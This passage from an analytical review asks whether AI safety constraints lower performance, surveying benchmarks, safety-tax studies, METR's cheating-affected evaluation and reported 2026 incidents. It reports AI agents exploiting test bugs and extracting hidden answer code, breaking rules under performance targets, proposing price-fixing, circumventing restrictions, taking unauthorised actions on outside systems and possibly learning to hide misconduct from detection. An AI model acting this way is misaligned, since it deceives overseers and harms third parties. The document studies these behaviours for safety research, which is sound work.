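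The constraint's effect on engagement is reported only for agents working alone. By GPT-3.5's ratings, their constrained tweets kept becoming more engaging, with improvement comparable to or better than that of unconstrained tweets. No such figure is given for the competition, in which the four competitors were either all constrained or all unconstrained. A constrained agent therefore never had to compete for attention with an unconstrained one, the situation in which restraint would be most likely to reduce performance.

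The same paper has better evidence on cost from a set of simulated office tasks. In one of them, an agent had to delete every entry containing the word "Test" from a to-do list. When one entry turned out to be protected, the unconstrained agent tried to change the entry's status to get round the protection. Across all the tasks, GPT-4 behaved unsafely in 22% of cases without a constraint. Two different constraints each reduced this to 7%. One made the model check each action after choosing it, and average helpfulness fell from 7.6 to 4.2. The other was Wan and colleagues' own method, and helpfulness fell only to 7.3. (A separate table in the paper gives a rate of 0.7% for what seems to be the same GPT-4 test, so the exact figures are doubtful.)

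Equally safe constraints can therefore differ greatly in how much they reduce performance. Part of the difference comes from extra computing. With five initial candidates, the method used nearly seven times as much text per task as the unconstrained agent and took about five times as long. An unconstrained agent that could also write nine versions and keep the most useful one might have scored higher than either, and would have been a fairer baseline.

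### Points and harm in text games

*Do the Rewards Justify the Means?* (Pan, Chan and colleagues, 2023) introduced MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark for the trade-off between score and harm, before language-model agents were running shops. It contains 134 text adventure games with more than half a million scenes. In each scene, an agent picks one of the listed actions, and it earns points for reaching the game's goals. Labels on the scenes separately record harm, including deception, injury to other characters and the pursuit of power.

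Because points and harm are recorded separately, researchers can check whether the choices that earn more points also do more harm. Pan and colleagues found some tension between earning points and avoiding harm. Agents trained only to earn points tended to learn harmful behaviour. Pan and colleagues then tried to steer agents away from harm, for example by adding moral instructions to a language model's prompt, or by lowering the value that a trained agent assigned to actions another model had labelled harmful.

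They concluded that designers can build agents that improve on both measures at once. This doesn't contradict the inequality from the theory section, because the agents were far from perfect players. Only a comparison with the same language model without steering measures how steering affects the points it earns. A steered model might earn more points than a random player and do less harm, but still earn fewer points than it would without steering.

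The games provide little evidence about long-run competition, because the agent plays alone through a story that somebody has already written. If the writer decided that a theft goes unnoticed, it goes unnoticed every time. An agent's score for stealing therefore depends on the writer's plot choices as much as on whether stealing is generally an advantage.

### Rules under a performance target

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) uses 40 workplace scenarios instead of an adventure story. Each scenario requires an agent to take several steps to reach a performance target, and each has two versions. The first version instructs the agent to produce the result, which tests whether it will obey an improper order. The second only gives the agent an incentive to reach the target, so any decision to break a rule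 is its own.

Violation rates across 12 models ranged from 1.3% to 71.4%, with nine models between 30% and 50%. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, one of the most capable models in the test, had the highest rate. Many models also labelled their own actions unethical when asked about them separately. Similarly, in the Arena, Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" but later proposed it.

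The models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. More importantly, the benchmark measures how often incentives lead models to break rules, but it doesn't follow a business over time, so it can't show whether breaking rules is profitable in the long run. An agent that falsifies a safety record to reach this month's target gets the same score whether an inspector would have caught it the next month or never.

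### Which violations have consequences

A rule that protects others can raise an agent's own score only if breaking it has consequences for the agent. Suppose a vending-machine agent owes a $3 refund to a customer who brings in $1 of profit a week. If the agent doesn't pay, there's a 20% chance that the customer never comes back. Withholding the refund saves $3, but loses an expected $8 if 40 weeks are left in the year, or $2 if 10 weeks are left.

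An agent that could work this out would pay refunds until about 15 weeks before the end and then stop. A rule that it must always pay refunds would make no difference until then and would cost it money afterwards. A short-sighted agent would refuse refunds from the start, so the same rule would raise its score. If customers always bought from the cheapest machine, however its owner had treated them, the rule would cost $3 per refund all year.

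Most of these competitions seem closer to the last case. Customers in the Arena choose mainly by price. Rivals can retaliate by cutting prices, and Opus 4.8 mentioned a tool for reporting unfair behaviour but concluded that the tool's rules did not cover quiet price coordination. Andon Labs' accounts mention no fines, lawsuits or lost licences. El and Zou's audience chose between messages and never found out that one had been false. Wan and colleagues' judge rated only how engaging a tweet was, so no one could lose followers for an offensive tweet. In MACHIAVELLI, harm reduces the score only where the game's writer put a punishment into the plot.

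Expecting a penalty can change an agent's behaviour even when no penalty exists. When Opus 4.8 turned down an unethical deal, its reasoning usually mentioned the risk of a penalty, and it sometimes speculated about what punishments Andon Labs had programmed. The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave ethical reasons instead. An agent that behaves well because it expects a penalty may stop once it learns there isn't one, so its designer would need real penalties as well as a rule.

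An experimenter could test when honesty improves performance by running the same model with and without the honesty rule at different levels of penalty, varying the chance that a cheated customer leaves, the size of a fine or the length of a ban. Andon Labs has also moved some of its testing to real markets, where such penalties already exist. In its *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models start businesses and compete for profit, and a cheated customer can complain to a bank or a court. But there have been few sales to study so far. One of the businesses, Same Day Funeral Programs, had made two sales and lost $503.

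## Why toy results may not transfer to real AI systems

For real language models, researchers have measured part of the cost of safety directly, by testing a model before and after safety training, which typically teaches it to refuse harmful requests. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the alignment tax as the difference between the two scores:

$$\Delta_{\text{tax}} = \Phi(\theta_{\text{pre}}) - \Phi(\theta_{\text{safe}}),$$

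where $\Phi$ is the score on a set of general tests, $\theta_{\text{pre}}$ is the model before safety training and $\theta_{\text{safe}}$ is the model afterwards.

### What safety training does to test scores

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, measured the effect on reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. They trained s1.1-32B, an openly available model, on 1,000 harmful questions with safe responses. Of the two datasets they used, DirectRefusal gave a short, fixed thought before each refusal, while SafeChain gave long reasoning. The table shows average accuracy on three maths and science tests and the share of 1,000 harmful prompts that the model answered harmfully.

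| Stage | Reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After DirectRefusal as well | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| After SafeChain instead | 56.3% | 30.8% |

DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers, but it made the model worse at reasoning than it was before any reasoning training. SafeChain halved the harmful answers and lowered accuracy by 7 points. Two other models also lost accuracy. For one of them, LIMO-32B, SafeChain reduced accuracy on science questions from 49.5% to 41.4%, while harmful answers stayed at about 30%.

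Huang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between safety and reasoning seems unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training, but their experiment can't establish this. DirectRefusal trains the model on 1,000 examples that contain very little thinking, and a model that learns to think briefly will do badly at hard maths whether or not it has become safer. Training a comparison model on 1,000 harmless questions with equally short thoughts would have separated the effect of safety training from the effect of brief thinking.

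Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, suspected that safety training lowers accuracy because the model trains on text that another model wrote. They had a smaller model, s1.1-7B, rewrite the safety examples in its own words before training on them. With the original DirectRefusal examples, its average accuracy fell from 57.8% to 18.5%. With the rewritten ones it fell only to 48.7%, while its safety score was 96.3% instead of 99.5%. On another dataset, R1-ACT, the model was equally safe with either version, but the original examples lowered accuracy by 36.7 points and the rewritten ones by 15.5. More than half of that 36.7-point loss therefore came from how the examples were written. *ThinkSafe* (2026), which also has the model generate its own safety examples, likewise reports a favourable balance between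 safety and reasoning.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, claim to have removed the tax altogether, in models with between 1.5 billion and 671 billion parameters. Each step of their training combines an update for safety, $g_s$, with an update for reasoning, $g_r$. If the two conflict, meaning that $\langle g_s, g_r \rangle < 0$, the method removes the conflicting part of the safety update:

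$$\tilde g_s = g_s - \frac{\langle g_s, g_r \rangle}{\|g_r\|^2}\, g_r.$$

For example, if the reasoning update is $(1, 0)$ and the safety update is $(-1, 2)$, the corrected safety update is $(0, 2)$, which no longer works against reasoning. This guarantee is only approximate because it ignores effects that matter when steps are large.

Sun and colleagues' definition of the tax can also hide a loss. They measure the overall tax against the original model, but during safety training the model is also trained on reasoning problems, which the original model has not practised. A model that gained 5 points from this practice and lost 3 to the safety training would show no tax. A fairer baseline is the same model after the same practice without the safety training, and they use a baseline of this kind when they derive the tax for a single step.

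Other results are mixed. *ReSI* (2026) found that accuracy on a hard science test stayed the same or improved for three models after safety training, while a fourth, Ministral, had larger losses on reasoning and knowledge tests. These were single-run comparisons, so small changes may be chance. *ReSI* also found that the rate of answering harmless requests rose from 96.0% to 98.8% for one model and fell by 2.8 points for Ministral. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which adds synthetic text about AI to a model's early training data, reports a marginal effect on general capabilities.

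*SafeGRPO* (2025) reports that safety training by reinforcement learning improved the general performance of models that handle both images and text. Competing methods reduced performance, partly because the models stopped putting their answers in the required format. A correct answer gets no credit if it isn't in the required box, so part of the measured loss may be unrelated to reasoning.

*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as an inevitable sacrifice of general performance. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that a loss is unavoidable, and the results above fit that advice better than the survey's definition. But none of these tests involves a long run. Refusing a harmful request doesn't improve a model's score on a later maths test, so the tests can't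 detect the kind of long-run gain found in the resource simulations.

### How the scoring of violations decides the result

In June, METR, an organisation that tests AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). METR defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, in hours of human work, that the model completes half of the time. This differs from an agent's planning horizon.

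GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. METR considers a model to be cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
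| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR does not consider any of these estimates robust. The three methods can give very different results. Suppose a model solves 30 of 100 tasks honestly, cheats on 40 and fails the remaining 30. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success and 50% if the tester discards the attempts where it cheated.

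The choice of figure also affects rankings. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, 11.3 hours would put GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, but 270 hours would put it far ahead of both. Even the lowest figure doesn't show how the model would perform under a ban on cheating that it couldn't break, because it might then have solved some of the same tasks honestly.

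### Training pauses in 2026

In 2026, agents built by OpenAI and Anthropic took unauthorised actions on other organisations' computer systems during security tests. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company consequently paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold in mid-August. OpenAI says meeting its new security standards caused great cost and delays.

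*OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports a second pause in September, after OpenAI disclosed more cases of agents exceeding their instructions. OpenAI said it expected to pause again. Training resumed on 1 October (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026), after an 11-day pause (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*).

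Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company paused external cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models and stopped higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks. Before the incidents, it had frozen changes to its training environments for about a month and moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy.

At least one further incident has occurred since training resumed. On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had prepared an unauthorised action a few weeks earlier but never carried it out, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. OpenAI suspects that the behaviour came from training meant to help models resist malicious instructions. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) argues that safety training can make a model less safe, and this incident may be an example.

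These accounts show that missing safeguards can set a developer back. They are not a controlled comparison, because they can't show how OpenAI would have fared if it had installed the safeguards a year earlier. Monitoring also takes computing power, which OpenAI estimates at about 20% of what the monitored model activity uses. OpenAI doesn't give an equivalent figure for the pause, so the two burdens can't be compared.

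The developers also chose to pause. A company that ignored the incidents would have lost no training time unless someone had forced it to stop. Condon mentions pressure from lawmakers and technology experts, which can give a developer a self-interested reason to protect other people, just as the threat to her licence gave the skipper one.

### Rules that protect other people

AnankeLabs' stabiliser follows a rule that protects the stabiliser itself, whereas most AI safety rules protect others. A model that refuses to help with a weapon, for example, is not preserving anything it needs for its next task.

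The difference grows with the length of the run. In the resource-world example, the stabiliser with a threshold of 25 scored 98 points over 1,000 steps and 848 over 10,000. Suppose each extraction also dumps waste on a neighbour, and a second rule makes the agent spend 0.2 points cleaning it up. The agent extracts 180 times in the shorter run and 1,680 times in the longer one, so the clean-up rule lowers its score by 36 points in the first and 336 in the second. A longer run therefore makes the threshold rule look better and the clean-up rule look worse. An experimenter could show this by switching each rule on separately in the same world.

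### What the designer of a toy world knows

The designer of a toy world knows at what point the resource collapses and can set the safety rule to prevent it. Suppose instead that the designer believes each extraction does 5 units of damage when it really does 30. The stabiliser extracts three times, repairs for 15 steps and still destroys the resource with its next extraction. It finishes with 2.5 points, while an agent that always extracts gets 4 because it loses no points to repairs.

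AI developers often don't know where the danger lies. Anthropic said its pre-release checks had not warned it of misalignment as severe as its 2026 incidents revealed. Researchers could test a rule under similar ignorance by having one team choose the damage figures and keep them secret while another team sets the threshold from a few noisy observations.

The designer also picks the opponent, and in the worked example one more step of planning reversed the result. Experimenters can address this by repeating the contest with longer planning horizons and reporting where the constrained agent's lead disappears. A real system might be able to plan much further ahead, but that doesn't guarantee that it will, as the kings in SovSim showed.

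### Agents that adapt and rules that leak

An agent that follows fixed rules can't look for loopholes. In one training run, Anthropic used a reward intended to encourage honesty, and the model learned to collect it by adding lots of disclaimers. Competitors can adapt too, and in the race models precautions often disappeared once developers copied the leader. An experiment that stops before the agents have adjusted to a rule may therefore get the long-run effect wrong. Experimenters should let the agents keep learning after the rule takes effect, then measure their scores again once their behaviour has settled.

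Toy worlds also tend to enforce their rules perfectly, but real AI systems can break theirs. In METR's test, GPT-5.6 Sol used strategies that the rules prohibited. OpenAI reports that its earlier models would stop and return to the user when they reached a restriction, while a newer model built for long tasks often kept trying to get around it.

Repeated attempts can get past a barrier that looks reliable. If each attempt independently has a 0.1% chance of getting through, a model that tries 1,000 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. An experimenter can test for this by first having capable agents attack the barrier, then running the contest with the barrier failing at the rate they achieved.

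### A share of cells is not a probability

The stabiliser's win rates depend on which parameter combinations AnankeLabs tested. To turn them into a probability of winning in the world, each combination needs a weight for how often it occurs:

$$P(\text{win}) = \sum_i p_i w_i,$$

where $w_i$ is 1 if the rule wins in combination $i$ and 0 if it loses, and $p_i$ is the probability of meeting that combination. The share of cells equals this probability only if the weights happen to favour winning and losing cells in proportion to their number, as equal weights do. If a rule wins in 60% of cells but nine real situations out of ten fall in the other 40%, the rule helps one time in ten.

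Some of the parameters have no clear counterpart in AI systems. Biologists can estimate the growth rate of a cod stock, but it is unclear what a chatbot's damage per action would be. A test would first have to measure drawbacks and benefits in real use, such as OpenAI's 20% for monitoring, and then simulate only the combinations that match.

### Models that recognise a test

A language model may suspect that its world is a simulation, which researchers call evaluation awareness. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Needham and colleagues that found it in openly available models. It also reports that simple classifiers were trained on the internal activity of six models to tell test prompts from ordinary ones. The best classifier for each model scored above 0.7, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. This shows that the information is present inside the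 models, but not that they act on it. An outside evaluator declined to assess one leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

Researchers disagree about whether larger models are more likely to recognise that they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites 2025 evidence from Chaudhary and colleagues that this awareness grows with model size. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which tested 37 open models, attributes it mainly to instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests.

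In *SayDo* (2026), language models controlled simulated robots in hazardous tasks. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which its reasoning suggested it suspected a test, and in 39% of the other episodes. Suspicion may not have caused the difference, because an obvious hazard could prompt both suspicion and caution. *SayDo* found no systematic influence of suspicion on outcomes. In one episode, the model reasoned that it was probably in a test and that refusing might be the correct answer, but still followed the risky instruction.

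Simulations can also overstate misconduct, because a model that thinks nobody can get hurt may behave more recklessly than it would in a real shop. Anthropic had told the models in its 2026 incidents that their environment was simulated, and they may have kept believing this after seeing evidence that they were on the real internet. The simulated shops and towns could therefore overstate misconduct for some models and understate it for others.

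Comparing the same model with and without a rule does not fully solve the problem, because the rule may make the model suspect a test. A prompt with the rule "do not lie to suppliers" sounds more like an ethics test than one with only a profit goal. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) found signs of test awareness 100 to 1,000 times as often in traditional alignment tests as in real use, while in tests that imitated real use the rates were within 2.6 times the real ones. To check whether a rule raises suspicion, an experimenter could measure the same signs with and without it and compare both rates with ordinary use.

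### Surviving with bad goals

Even a rule that transfers perfectly may only keep a harmful agent running for longer. In the resource example, the agent that always extracts does so 20 times before the resource collapses, while the stabiliser extracts 180 times in 1,000 steps. If each extraction hurts a neighbour by the same amount and nobody cleans up, the constrained agent does nine times as much harm. Survival rates don't measure this harm. All ten agents in the Gemini town survived, but that town had the most crime.

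METR has a related worry about real models. It was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's misconduct was easy to see, but says it could become more concerned if future models showed much less misconduct, because they might have learned to evade detection. Hiding misconduct would protect such a model from its developer without improving its goals.

### What toy models can establish

Toy models are still useful. A simulated world with a single resource provides a counterexample to the claim that a safety constraint always lowers an agent's score. Its rules are also simple enough for anyone to work out why the constraint helped. Real systems rarely allow such a clear explanation, because two companies' models differ in many ways and nobody can rerun the summer of 2026 with better safeguards to compare the results.

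Researchers can also test an explanation from a toy world in other systems. If short-sightedness explains the stabiliser's lead, a similar rule should help language models most on tasks where they plan worst. If the rule helps just as much where they plan well, the explanation is wrong or incomplete.

### A better experiment

Developers can already change one thing about a model and keep the rest the same. Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments in which cheating could earn rewards, then ran it through simulated security incidents. The trained model attacked simulated systems outside its test environment, while the same model before that training did not misbehave to the same degree. This experiment varied the training instead of a safety constraint and measured misconduct instead of long-run performance, but an experiment on constraints could use the same method.

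Suppose a language model runs a fishing company for twenty simulated years. A catch limit protects the cod the company depends on, and a separate rule protects turtles, which don't affect its profit. The model, tools and computing budget are the same in every run, and only the rules and the information about fish stocks vary. Testing the catch limit takes four conditions, because the company can also learn something from the limit about how much it can safely catch.

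| | No limit | Enforced limit |
|---|---|---|
| Company not told the safe catch | A | B |
| Company told the safe catch | C | D |

The difference between C and A is the value of the information, and the difference between D and C is the effect of the restriction itself. Many of the studies in effect compare only B with A, which mixes these two effects. The experimenter should also calculate the best possible catch over all twenty years, which is feasible in a simulated sea, and run a planner that looks ahead to the final year. That would show whether the limit beats a strong optimiser or only a poor one.

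Other companies should fish the same stock and keep adapting after the rules take effect. The limit should apply to one company in some runs and to all of them in others.

The experimenter should measure drowned turtles, the remaining cod and the other companies' catches separately. If the experimenter combines them with the company's profit in a single score, a large catch can hide a great deal of harm. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* also recommends separating whether an agent completed its task from whether it stayed within the authority it was given, a distinction that tests of refusal leave out. If the company breaks a rule, the experimenter should report its profit with and without the gains from the violation.

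Before the first run, the experimenter should publish the fish's growth rate, the run length, the number of runs and the main measure of success. Someone who didn't write the rules should choose the growth rate, using data from real fisheries. If the main measure is survival, and the true rates are 80% without the limit and 90% with it, the experiment needs about 200 runs per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, whereas SovSim used five. Testing two versions of B and D, one with a single company bound by the limit and one with all of them bound, makes six groups, so the catch limit alone needs 1,200 runs.
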